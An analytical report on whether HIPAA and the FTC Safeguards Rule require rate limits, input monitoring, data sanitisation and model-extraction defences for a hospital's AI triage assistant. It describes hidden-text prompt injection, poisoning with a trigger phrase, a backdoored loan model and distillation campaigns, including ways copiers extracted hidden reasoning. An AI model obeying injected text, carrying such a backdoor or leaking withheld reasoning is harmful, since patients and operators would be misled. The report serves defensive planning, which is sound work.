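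### A poisoned model that gives wrong advice

A planted sample changes how the triage assistant rates future patients, but it can leave every existing record unchanged. The Security Rule defines integrity as freedom from unauthorised alteration or destruction, which is different from accuracy. The hospital could argue that a wrong rating is corrupted patient data, since the vendor creates each rating about an identifiable person, but nobody altered the rating after the model produced it. The letter with white text raises the same problem.

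The hospital would have a much stronger case if an intruder had changed patients' stored records before the vendor used them for fine-tuning. Section 164.312(c) requires policies and procedures to protect patient data from "improper alteration or destruction", and the intruder's changes would clearly be improper alteration.

The Security Rule applies less directly to poisoning of the base model. It requires the vendor to obtain assurances from subcontractors that handle patient data on its behalf. Because the triage vendor hosts the system itself, the base-model company may never receive patient data. It would then owe the vendor no HIPAA duties, even if its carelessness had let the backdoor in.

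For a lender, the equivalent might be a loan-screening model that approves any application containing a secret phrase. The lender could lose a great deal of money without anyone compromising a customer's record. The Safeguards Rule defines a "security event" to include misuse of an information system, but the lender's incident response plan only has to cover security events that materially affect customer information.

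### Duties that apply whatever the risk assessment finds

Some provisions impose specific duties, and those on logs are the most useful for input monitoring. Section 164.312(b) of the Security Rule requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use patient data. Section 164.308 requires regular review of records such as audit logs. The triage assistant uses patient data, so the vendor must log its activity and have someone review the logs.

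Neither provision specifies what the reviewer should look for, so checking for failed logins and access at odd hours might be enough. The rule also mentions procedures against malicious software, but it defines this as software "designed to damage or disrupt a system", which hardly describes an English sentence in a patient's letter.

Section 314.4(c)(8) of the Safeguards Rule comes closer to the problem. It requires the institution to "monitor and log the activity of authorized users" and to detect when they access customer information without authorisation, misuse it or tamper with it. The rule expressly counts customers as authorised users, so it covers an attacker with a genuine account.

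A lender with a chat assistant must therefore watch for customers who use prompt injection to read someone else's file. Section 314.4(c)(1) also requires the lender to restrict customers to their own information. The lender may choose how, and could reasonably keep other customers' files out of the assistant's reach instead of filtering its inputs. Neither duty covers a customer who copies the model without obtaining anyone's information.

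The provision of the Security Rule closest to a rate limit is unique user identification. The vendor must give each user a name or number so that it can track who is using the system. This would help the vendor cap each patient's messages, but the rule doesn't require a cap.

The Safeguards Rule is more explicit about testing. An institution without effective continuous monitoring must run a penetration test every year and a vulnerability assessment at least every six months. The definition of a penetration test covers attempts to defeat a system's security features from outside or inside. This is broad enough to include prompt injection, but a tester who attacked only the login page and the database would also satisfy it. Institutions with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from these tests, so a small lender may have no testing of this kind to ask its vendor about.

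Under section 314.4(c)(4), the institution must also have procedures for evaluating or testing the security of externally developed applications that it uses to transmit, access or store customer information. This would cover a lender's chat assistant from an outside supplier, but the lender could satisfy the wording with a conventional software review that doesn't test for attacks on the model.

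### Incident reports under HIPAA

HIPAA may help the hospital learn of attacks more than it helps prevent them. The contract must require the vendor to report any security incident it becomes aware of. The Security Rule's definition of an incident covers both attempted and successful attacks, including unauthorised access to information and "interference with system operations".

A patient who deliberately stalled the queue with thousands of long messages would probably cause a reportable incident, even if no records leaked. The white-text letter might also qualify, as an attempt to interfere with the system's operation. This coverage is broader than that of Blackbaud's breach clause, which depended on the confidentiality of the customer's information.

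The copied model is a harder case. The definition covers unauthorised use of "information", not only patient data. But section 164.302 applies the whole rule "with respect to electronic protected health information", so the vendor could argue that copying a model that contains none falls outside the rule.

Another weakness is that the rule sets no deadline for these reports. HHS says the parties may decide the timing and frequency themselves, subject to the separate breach notification rule. It also says a large organisation may experience more than 1,000 security incidents an hour, so the contract has to specify which attacks need a prompt call and which can wait for a monthly summary.

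### Duties that depend on the risk assessment

Whether the vendor needs rate limits, input filters and extraction defences depends mostly on its risk assessment. Section 164.308 of the Security Rule requires the vendor to make an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to patient data, then reduce them to a reasonable and appropriate level. The argument from flexible duties is strongest here. If someone could use the triage assistant to extract patients' records, a vendor that ignored the possibility would not have made a thorough assessment.

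The vendor still chooses the remedy. Section 164.306(b) requires it to consider its size and technical capabilities, the cost of each measure, and the probability and seriousness of the risk. If a flood of messages threatens the availability of patient data, the vendor could reasonably set a rate limit on each account, but it could also reasonably buy more computing capacity or route urgent cases to a nurse by telephone.

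The Security Rule labels some measures "addressable", including encryption and electronic checks that nobody has altered patient data. The vendor must still adopt an addressable measure if it is reasonable and appropriate, or else document why it is not and use an equivalent if that would be reasonable. This procedure applies only to measures the rule lists, so the vendor does not have to document why it has no extraction defences, just as it does not have to explain leaving out a NIST control that was never in its baseline.

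HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) has recently put more emphasis on what organisations do after a risk assessment. In an April 2026 video, summarised in Mintz's *OCR Video Emphasizes Ongoing Risk Management Under the HIPAA Security Rule* (2026), OCR stressed that organisations must act on the risks they identify. Policies alone are not enough evidence, and OCR looks for proof of implementation, such as configuration settings, monitoring records and plans with dates for fixing problems. It cited one organisation whose four-character minimum password length fell below the "reasonable and appropriate" standard.

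An organisation that knows about a risk and does not address it may face a finding of wilful neglect, with substantial penalties if it does not correct the violation within 30 days. Carrington Coleman's *Wade's Health Law Highlights for June 2, 2026* (2026) reports that NIST certifications and HITRUST credentials do not satisfy the duty to manage risk. A triage vendor with an AI certificate would still have to show that it had dealt with the risks identified in its own assessment.

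OCR enforces these duties. On 23 April 2026 it announced settlements with four organisations over ransomware attacks that affected more than 427,000 people in total, according to Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026). Risk analysis was central to all four settlements. They are good evidence that OCR can enforce a general duty, but ransomware is a familiar threat, so a vendor cannot infer from them how thoroughly OCR would expect it to consider prompt injection.

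The Safeguards Rule has a similar structure but is more permissive. The institution must identify reasonably foreseeable risks to customer information and design safeguards to control them. Its written assessment must describe how each risk will be "mitigated or accepted". A lender could therefore record model extraction as an accepted risk, at least if the model reveals nothing about customers. A hospital's vendor has less room to accept a serious risk to patient data, because HIPAA requires it to reduce the risk to a reasonable level.

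### De-identified records and planted samples

A vendor asked about its training data may say that it de-identifies every record "in accordance with HIPAA". The de-identification standard is in section 164.514 of HIPAA's Privacy Rule. An organisation can meet it by removing eighteen kinds of identifier, such as names, account numbers and exact dates, or by having a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

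Both de-identification methods are meant to hide whose record it is, not to check whether the record is genuine. For example, a patient could send many messages that combine an odd phrase with invented symptoms of a heart attack. If nurses mark the messages urgent and they enter the fine-tuning data, the assistant may learn to associate the phrase with urgency. De-identification would remove the patient's name and account number but leave the phrase and the urgency rating, which are enough for the attack to work.

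De-identification could even make the attack harder to investigate. Without account numbers, the vendor may not be able to tell that one person sent all the suspicious messages, unless it has kept a separate code that links them. Properly de-identified data also falls outside the Security Rule, so the rule's duty to prevent improper alteration no longer applies to that copy. De-identification helps protect patients' privacy, but the vendor needs a separate check for planted samples, ideally before it removes the information that would help trace them.

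The Safeguards Rule similarly excludes "blind data" that contains no personal identifiers such as names, addresses or account numbers. It also requires institutions to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to provide a product or service, but the exceptions are wide. A lender can keep information, including in old training data, for a legitimate business purpose or where targeted disposal is not reasonably feasible because of how it maintains the information. A model that has memorised one customer's details among millions of others could well fall within the second exception.

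### The proposed HIPAA rule

HHS published its proposal to strengthen the Security Rule in January 2025 but has not finalised it. The government's 2026 regulatory agenda moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the proposal as a "long-term action" (Higgins and Hafkey, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are not fixed. The current rule remains in effect in the meantime, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*.

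A different HIPAA rule became final in late 2026. The Government Accountability Office's review *Department of Health and Human Services* shows that this rule changes the Privacy Rule to support coordinated care. To avoid confusion, a vendor that refers to "the new HIPAA rule" should say which one it means.

The proposal discusses AI in a request for information about new technologies. HHS expects a regulated organisation to include AI tools in its risk analysis. The analysis must consider how much patient data the tool can access, who receives that data and who sees the output. The proposal would also require a written inventory of technology, and HHS would expect it to include AI software, including software trained on patient data.

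The AI passage mentions none of the four measures. It is mostly about leaks of patient data and criminals who use AI to write phishing messages or malicious code. HHS maintains that the Security Rule is technology-neutral, so organisations can secure new technology by complying with it. But HHS also asked the public whether some technologies might cause harm that the rule "could not mitigate without modification".

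Other parts of the proposal would help the hospital indirectly. They would abolish the "addressable" category and require penetration tests every year and vulnerability scans every six months. Each year, the hospital would also have to obtain written verification from the vendor that it had deployed the rule's technical safeguards, based on an analysis of the vendor's systems by someone with appropriate cybersecurity expertise. Because the verification would follow the rule's list of safeguards, it could be complete and accurate without mentioning prompt injection or extraction.

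The proposal also has a drafting problem similar to the hospital's. The EHR Association, which represents companies that make electronic health records systems, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (November 2026) that parts of the proposal refer to outside standards without naming them. For example, it would require encryption to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards". If those companies are unsure which encryption standards prevail, a hospital will find it even harder to prove what the prevailing standard is for detecting poisoned data.

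Even if HHS publishes the rule in July 2027 as planned, the hospital would have to wait for any benefit. The rule would take effect 60 days later, and organisations would then have another 180 days to comply, until early 2028. Some existing contracts with business associates could remain unchanged until about September 2028.

### New York's view of rate limits

New York provides the clearest example of a regulator expecting a rate limit. In January 2025, PayPal agreed to pay $2 million for violating Part 500, the state's cybersecurity regulation. According to *PayPal to Pay NYS $2M for Violating DFS's Cybersecurity Regulation* (2025), the Department of Financial Services found that PayPal had not required multi-factor authentication or used "controls such as CAPTCHA or rate limiting" to prevent unauthorised access.

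The attackers used credential stuffing, which means trying large numbers of stolen usernames and passwords. They reached tax forms containing customers' Social Security numbers. PayPal stopped the attack by adding CAPTCHA and rate limiting, according to JD Supra's *Lessons from PayPal's $2 Million Cybersecurity Settlement*.

A regulator faulted a company for lacking rate limits, among other controls, under a duty to use effective controls against unauthorised access. This supports the view that a general rule can require a specific measure. But those limits would apply to logins, so they wouldn't stop a rival who logs in successfully and copies the triage assistant. The case also concerned customers' personal information, so it offers little guidance on a model that reveals none.

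The department's guidance on AI is less specific. Its October 2024 letter warned firms that use or develop AI about weaknesses in their supply chains and the risk of pooling data to build their own systems, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *AI at the gate*. That gives a bank reason to ask where a base model came from. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* lists the four recommendations in the May 2026 advisory on frontier models: firms should fix vulnerabilities faster, map their dependence on suppliers, test AI-generated code, and check that their logging and alerts can keep up with AI-enabled attacks. None of these is one of the four measures, although better logging would make input monitoring easier.

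HHS's general guidance has stayed closer to ordinary security. OCR's January 2026 newsletter covered system hardening and security baselines, according to Baker Donelson's *OCR's Latest HIPAA Guidance*. Hardening would protect the servers that run the triage model, but it would not stop the white-text letter, which arrives through a channel the vendor has to keep open.

### Required, arguable or outside the rules

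Neither federal rule requires any of the four measures by name. The table lists the related duties the rules definitely impose, the measures a customer could argue they cover, and the measures they do not cover.

| Measure | HIPAA Security Rule | FTC Safeguards Rule |
|---|---|---|
| API rate limiting | Arguable, to keep patient data available | Arguable, to prevent bulk access to customer information |
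| Adversarial input monitoring | Logging and review required; searching for hidden instructions arguable | Monitoring for misuse of customer information required; searching for hidden instructions arguable |
| Training-data sanitisation (malicious samples) | Protection of stored records from tampering required; checks on samples that patients submit arguable; public data in a base model outside | Checks on customers' records arguable; public data in a base model outside |
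| Training-data sanitisation (personal data) | Protection of patient data required; removal before training arguable | Protection of customer information required; removal before training arguable |
| Model extraction defences | Arguable if the model can reveal patient data; otherwise outside | Arguable if the model can reveal customer information; otherwise outside |

The hospital can strengthen the arguable entries without inventing a new standard. Its contract could require the vendor's HIPAA risk analysis to cover prompt injection, poisoning, overload and extraction, and entitle the hospital to see the results. Once the vendor has recorded one of these as a serious risk to patient data, it will struggle to justify doing nothing about it.

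This will not cover everything the hospital cares about. A vendor could correctly conclude that copying the assistant's ratings poses no risk to patient data, or that a poisoned base model leaves every stored record intact. To cover those attacks, the hospital needs the vendor to have a duty to protect the model and its outputs, which a promise to comply with HIPAA does not include.

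## Do rate limits and extraction defences stop model copying?

HIPAA does not require the triage vendor to stop a rival from copying the assistant with invented cases, so the hospital may want to require this by contract. It would probably ask first for a rate limit, which is the simplest defence to describe and check. But a rate limit applies to each account separately, and the copiers that AI companies reported in 2026 often had thousands of accounts.

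### How much a rate limit lets through

Many rate limits work like a bucket of permits. The bucket holds at most *b* permits, each request uses one, and the system adds *r* permits a day until the bucket is full again. When it is empty, the system refuses further requests or makes them wait. Engineers call this a token bucket, although its tokens are permits and not units of text. An account that starts with a full bucket can send at most

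*b* + *rt*

requests in *t* days. Someone with *N* such accounts can send

*N*(*b* + *rt*).

The vendor sets *b* and *r*, but the copier has a good deal of control over *N*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese AI companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a request and its answer, so the average account sent about 667 requests. Under a limit of 1,000 requests a day per account with no burst allowance (*b* = 0), sending 16 million requests would take one account 16,000 days, or about 44 years, but would take 24,000 accounts about 16 hours.

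The average hides large differences. One of the three, Moonshot AI, made over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, which means at least 3,400 each. The same limit would have made that campaign take at least several days, and perhaps a month, which is still not long for a company training a model.

Later campaigns were larger, and several sent fewer requests per account each day. The table uses figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), and the last column divides the number of requests by the number of accounts and days.

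| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, passing its own customers' requests to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

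A cap of 1,000 requests a day would not have limited a typical account in any of these campaigns, even Alibaba's at its peak, though some accounts must have sent more than the average. A cap low enough to interfere with the last two campaigns would make the service useless to most paying customers.

An attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models was even more dispersed. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests over two days in July, or about four each.

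A hospital can set much tighter limits than a company that sells a general-purpose model, because few patients need to send more than, say, 20 messages a day. At that rate, a rival would need 250 days to collect 100,000 rated cases with 20 patient accounts, but only two and a half days with 2,000. The rival will struggle to get 2,000 accounts if the hospital opens them only for registered patients, but if anyone with an email address can sign up, the cap would do little to slow it.

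### Catching accounts early

The limit becomes more useful if the vendor also closes suspicious accounts quickly. If the vendor takes *d* days to close an account, the copier gets at most *b* + *rd* answers from it. Collecting *Q* answers then takes at least *Q*/(*b* + *rd*) accounts.

Anthropic has closed some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day and no burst allowance, an account closed after two hours could have sent about 83. A copier who wanted 16 million answers would need roughly 192,000 accounts, eight times as many as in the February report. But if each new account had a burst allowance of 1,000 requests, fewer than 15,000 would be enough. A vendor should therefore give new accounts a small allowance and raise it as they establish a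 record of normal use.

Copiers prepare to lose accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Many copiers go through proxy services, which resell access to models and open accounts in bulk. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests so that each account looked more ordinary.

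Some copiers don't need to query the model. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from intermediaries that had logged them. No limit on SenseTime's accounts could have prevented this. The hospital should ask whether the triage vendor sends patients' messages through any intermediary that could keep them, which matters for privacy as well as copying.

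### What rate limits still achieve

A rate limit is still worth having because it helps keep the service available. A patient who floods the queue runs out of permits, so other patients' messages get through. The limit also lets the vendor calculate the most any account could cost it in a day. For both purposes, the limit should count the amount of text as well as the number of requests, because one enormous message can use more computation than many ordinary ones.

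Limits also reduce the damage from stolen credentials. In one case in Anthropic's September report, an intruder used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A cap would have restricted how much the intruder could use the model and how large a bill the key's owner might face, though it would not have kept the intruder out.

Rate limits mainly make a copier open more accounts, which cost money and leave traces. According to Anthropic, for example, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. However low a vendor sets its limit, it will miss such traces unless it compares accounts with one another.

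### Early research on extraction

Researchers first tried to recover a model's parameters. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied models hosted on commercial services, including Amazon's, using the probabilities returned by their queries. Some were logistic regression models, which convert a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Each probability gives an equation for the unknown weights, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries can reveal a model with *d* inputs, which is too few for any practical rate limit to prevent. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI language models for under $20, again using detailed probabilities from the API. These attacks are why HITRUST wants vendors to limit the precision of outputs. Lower precision makes parameters much harder to calculate, but a rival can still train another model on ordinary answers.

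### Hiding the model's reasoning

In the 2026 campaigns, copiers wanted good training examples, especially the model's chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that copiers try to extract the full chain of thought to train their own models on, and that companies typically hide it from users. Anthropic and OpenAI both give users a summary instead.

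Both companies tested how much this helps by training models on either summaries or the full reasoning and comparing the results. The scores below come from 许 for Anthropic and 日本時事新聞 for OpenAI.

| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI: ExploitBench (exploiting known software flaws) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
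| OpenAI: SEC-bench Pro (cybersecurity) | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on the full reasoning produced better copies, but the model trained on summaries of Claude's reasoning still solved more than seven in ten of the programming problems. OpenAI's result also depended on how much text the copy could write before answering. The table gives the scores at the largest allowance, but at a small one the order on ExploitBench reversed, and the model trained on summaries scored 18.0% while the model trained on full reasoning scored 13.6%. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying less effective but does not prevent it.

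Copiers have found several ways to extract hidden reasoning. Some asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. Others exploited a developer feature in which Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning, which the developer sends back so that the model can continue where it stopped. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into readable text.

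OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a similar campaign. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing what it was supposed to withhold, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. This is good evidence for treating extraction separately in a contract, since a vendor could have kept every ordinary promise about encryption and database security and still lost the material.

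Both companies responded by tying the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the model can no longer use the reasoning that followed. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also scans the values its models send to outside software tools, because a model could leak its reasoning there without showing it in an answer.

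Hiding the reasoning would do less to protect the triage assistant from copying, because a rival mainly wants its ratings. A nurse may also want to know why a case is urgent, and a rival with access to her screen or account could read any explanation she receives.

### Detection, verification and altered answers

Both companies use classifiers, which are smaller models that sort requests into types, to find and block extraction attempts. They also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

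Anthropic's warning signs include very high volume in a few subjects, repetitive structure, and content that would be valuable for training. These signs would be harder to use at the hospital, where every genuine message is about symptoms and many are alike. The vendor might do better to look for an unusual mix of cases, because real patients mostly report common complaints, while a rival may want an even spread that includes rare ones.

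Account verification directly targets the number of accounts copiers can use. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which copiers had often exploited. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 日本時事新聞. Both companies share technical clues with other AI developers. A small triage vendor could use these clues if a base-model company passed them on, but it would have few of its own to share.

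A vendor can also change its model's answers to make them less useful for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) tested one method on two sets of mathematics problems. The method changes how the original model (the teacher) chooses the words of its reasoning. It aims to keep the teacher's answers correct while making the text less useful for training a copy (the student). At the same teacher accuracy, students trained on the altered text did significantly worse than those trained on normally generated text.

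In a recorded talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, the speaker says that with a teacher that is right 80% of the time, the method lowers student accuracy from 62% to about 45%. The altered reasoning mostly looks sensible but has odd fragments, such as computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expects that a determined copier could get round the method by filtering the text. School mathematics is also an easy test, because each problem has one correct answer against which to check that the teacher has not got worse, whereas a triage rating often has none.

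### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) provides the best evidence from a working service. Anthropic estimates that its new methods have cut the data that copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%, though it describes the evidence as early.

That is a large reduction, but it applies only to reasoning tokens. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure as the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which is now 10 to 100 times lower. A copier could still collect many summaries and final answers without affecting this figure. The figure also covers only Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞, although copiers have reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. It also excludes any extraction that Anthropic doesn't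 notice.

Even a 90% reduction may leave a copier with plenty of exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. A tenth of that would be about 15 million, nearly as many as the total for all three companies in the February report. Anthropic's research found that copying can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

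Copiers can also switch to a less protected model. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model. Anthropic says Zhipu moved to an older Claude model and another US company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. This suggests that Fable's safeguards worked, but also that protecting one model may send copiers to others. Someone who wants medical examples could turn next to a triage vendor with weak defences.

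OpenAI has published test results instead of an estimate from real traffic. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, dated 20 November 2026, describes a layered approach of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In the tests, six attacking models tried to extract hidden reasoning and adapted their methods to what they saw. They had only the information an outside user would have. 日本時事新聞 reports the average success rates.

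| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The improvement is too large to dismiss, and attackers that adapt are a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. But OpenAI changed both the model and the defences between the two columns, so the results do not show how much each contributed. They also measure only whether an attacker can obtain the reasoning, not whether a rival can build a good copy.

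A low average success rate also offers less protection when attackers can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have about an 86% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, which can help attackers because they can repeat whatever works. Anthropic describes a company that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. A vendor needs to notice the testing phase and fix the weaknesses before the attacker exploits them at scale.

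### The US government's advisory and the dispute over copying

In September 2026 three US agencies endorsed much the same set of defences. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) makes three recommendations to US AI companies:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Signs include new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and subscriptions with unusually heavy use.
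- Subtly alter the responses to suspected copying attempts, so that copiers gain less from them.
- Share intelligence, so that model developers, cloud platforms and companies that resell API access can connect activity spread across their services.

None of these three recommendations is a rate limit, but the first depends on limits because it treats an account that reaches its maximum on the first day as suspicious.

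The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying US models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and say the practice is the core of the companies' AI development. China rejected the claims the next day (Associated Press, 2026). The Chinese embassy had called a similar accusation in an earlier White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

The advisory lists models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The advisory also dates R1 to early 2025, before either was released. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their account of DeepSeek does not mention any. This discrepancy does not disprove the copying, but it is a reason to treat the advisory's details with some caution.

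Others accept that copying happened but question how much it mattered. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, judged that the use Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but considered the use by Moonshot and MiniMax much broader. That was a fair reading of the February figures, since DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges. Anthropic has since attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, so the February judgement cannot settle the question now.

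Commentators also disagree about how unusual the practice is. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry-standard technique and the use of closed APIs for it a long-standing grey area, noting that Elon Musk's xAI had distilled from OpenAI. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that some developers sell distillation tools to their own customers. The companies object to copying without permission, largely on contractual grounds. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged the copying a breach of their terms of service.

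This lesson applies to a hospital whatever its view on China, because the company copying its assistant could be a local rival with a few dozen patient accounts. The hospital's terms for patients should therefore forbid using the assistant's answers to train another model. Without that ban, it may have little to enforce if it catches a rival doing so. Terms will not deter everyone, and technical defences have limits too. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, another think tank, describes industry's defences as necessary but insufficient and argues for government action.

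### What the defences cost legitimate users

Classifiers sometimes block honest requests. Anthropic's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to 许. If a classifier at the hospital had the same rate and patients sent 3,000 messages a day, it might block up to three genuine ones daily. A programmer can rephrase a blocked request, but a patient with chest pain may assume that the message reached a nurse, so the hospital would need to send blocked messages straight to a person. OpenAI's November account does not include a false-positive rate, as 日本時事新聞 notes, so its customers cannot make this rough estimate.

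Since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated extraction attempts more expensive, but honest customers also pay when their requests are blocked by mistake. Anthropic also imposes stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning.

*Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's instructions for developers, contains the most detailed record of lost functions. On the newer Claude models it covers, the API checks whether anything before a piece of reasoning has changed since the model produced that reasoning. If so, the API rejects the request or drops that reasoning and any later reasoning, as the developer chooses. The check applies by default to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

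Developers can trigger the check by making ordinary changes to the earlier part of a conversation, such as updating the date in the model's standing instructions, shortening old results to save money, summarising earlier messages or adding a tool. Developers with older accounts might not notice the problem, because their own tests run without errors while customers with newer accounts get rejections. Software that only adds to the end of a conversation is unaffected.

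OpenAI's version has similar effects. When the system discards earlier reasoning, the model has to work through the problem again, so the developer may face higher costs, longer waits and sometimes worse answers. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation rather than rewriting it, and offers its own method for shortening long conversations.

O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning. Users pay for that text, and it often shows the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. Without it, a faulty process may run longer before anyone notices. This is a serious objection for systems that act on their own, although O'Shei accepts that the chain of thought is not always reliable. A vendor that hosts its own model, as the triage vendor does, can avoid most of the problem by keeping the full reasoning for investigations and showing users less. A vendor that reaches a base model through another company's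 API may never have the full text.

Altering answers is the most troubling defence for a hospital. A patient or nurse can find out that a system has blocked a message, but if the vendor wrongly suspected a patient's account and subtly changed its ratings, the nurse would see an ordinary rating and have no reason to doubt it. Deliberately worse answers may be tolerable in a service that helps people write software, but not in triage, and the contract should forbid them.

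New contract terms can also restrict honest customers. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's policies prohibit using its models or their output to create training data, grade answers or select data for an AI that would replace its own, even when the work is done for another company. A vendor that uses an OpenAI model to grade its triage assistant's practice answers should check whether the assistant counts as a replacement.

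### Whom extraction defences protect

Extraction defences mainly protect a company from rivals who would copy its model. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that these defences also protect the public, because a copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. That argument is stronger for models that can find software flaws or assist with biology than for a model that sorts patients by urgency.

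The base-model company's defences would do little to stop a rival from copying the triage assistant. The vendor runs the assistant on its own servers, so the rival's invented cases never pass through the base-model company's classifiers or account checks. If the vendor advertises that its base model has strong protection against distillation, the hospital should ask what protects the fine-tuned version.

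A vendor usually has reason to prevent copying, since a cheaper rival would take its customers, but the incentive is not always strong because copiers may also be paying customers. Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers, and it acknowledged that doing nothing would have been easier. A small vendor that charges per request might be slow to investigate its busiest account.

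The hospital has the most at stake, and the strongest case for a specific duty on the vendor, when its data shaped the model. The assistant learned from the hospital's records how its nurses judge urgency, and a copy could give a competitor that knowledge. The vendor might lose little from this if it sells a different version to every hospital, so the hospital cannot assume that the vendor will defend the fine-tuned model as carefully as its core product. If the vendor had built the assistant without the hospital's data, a copy would mostly harm the vendor, and the hospital could reasonably use its bargaining power on something else.

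## Can adversarial input monitoring be relied on?

The patient with the white-text letter needs only one request to manipulate the triage assistant, whereas a rival needs thousands to copy it. No rate limit would stop the letter, so the vendor has to inspect its contents.

### What a monitor inspects

The simplest monitor examines one request at a time. Before a patient's message reaches the triage model, a classifier scores how likely the message is to be an attack. If the score passes the vendor's threshold, the system can block the message, send it to a person or just record it.

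Some attacks only show up across several requests. A patient who submits the same letter forty times with small changes may be looking for a version that works. To detect this, the vendor has to group requests by account and keep them long enough to compare, so the contract must also cover how long the vendor may store patients' messages.

The monitor also has to cover material the user did not type, such as attached letters, web pages and results from other software. A monitor that reads only the patient's typed message would miss the white-text letter.

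Finally, the vendor can check the model's answers. This works well when an answer contains another patient's name. The one-word answer "urgent" is harder to check because it looks normal unless the monitor compares it with the symptoms.

A firewall filters network traffic by its source, its destination or known patterns, and a check for malformed input rejects files with invalid syntax. Both can be strict because someone has specified exactly what they should reject, but the white-text letter would pass both. A monitor has to judge the purpose of ordinary language, which is difficult because a doctor's genuine letter may also ask the hospital to see a patient urgently.

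RAND lists firewalls, input validation, monitoring for unusual inputs and outputs, and tamper-evident logs as separate controls. It links validation and monitoring, but not firewalls, to prompt injection. Attacks are also becoming harder to catch with fixed patterns. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI observed in its March 2026 guidance that the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of persuasion fraudsters use on people.

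### False alarms and the staff to check them

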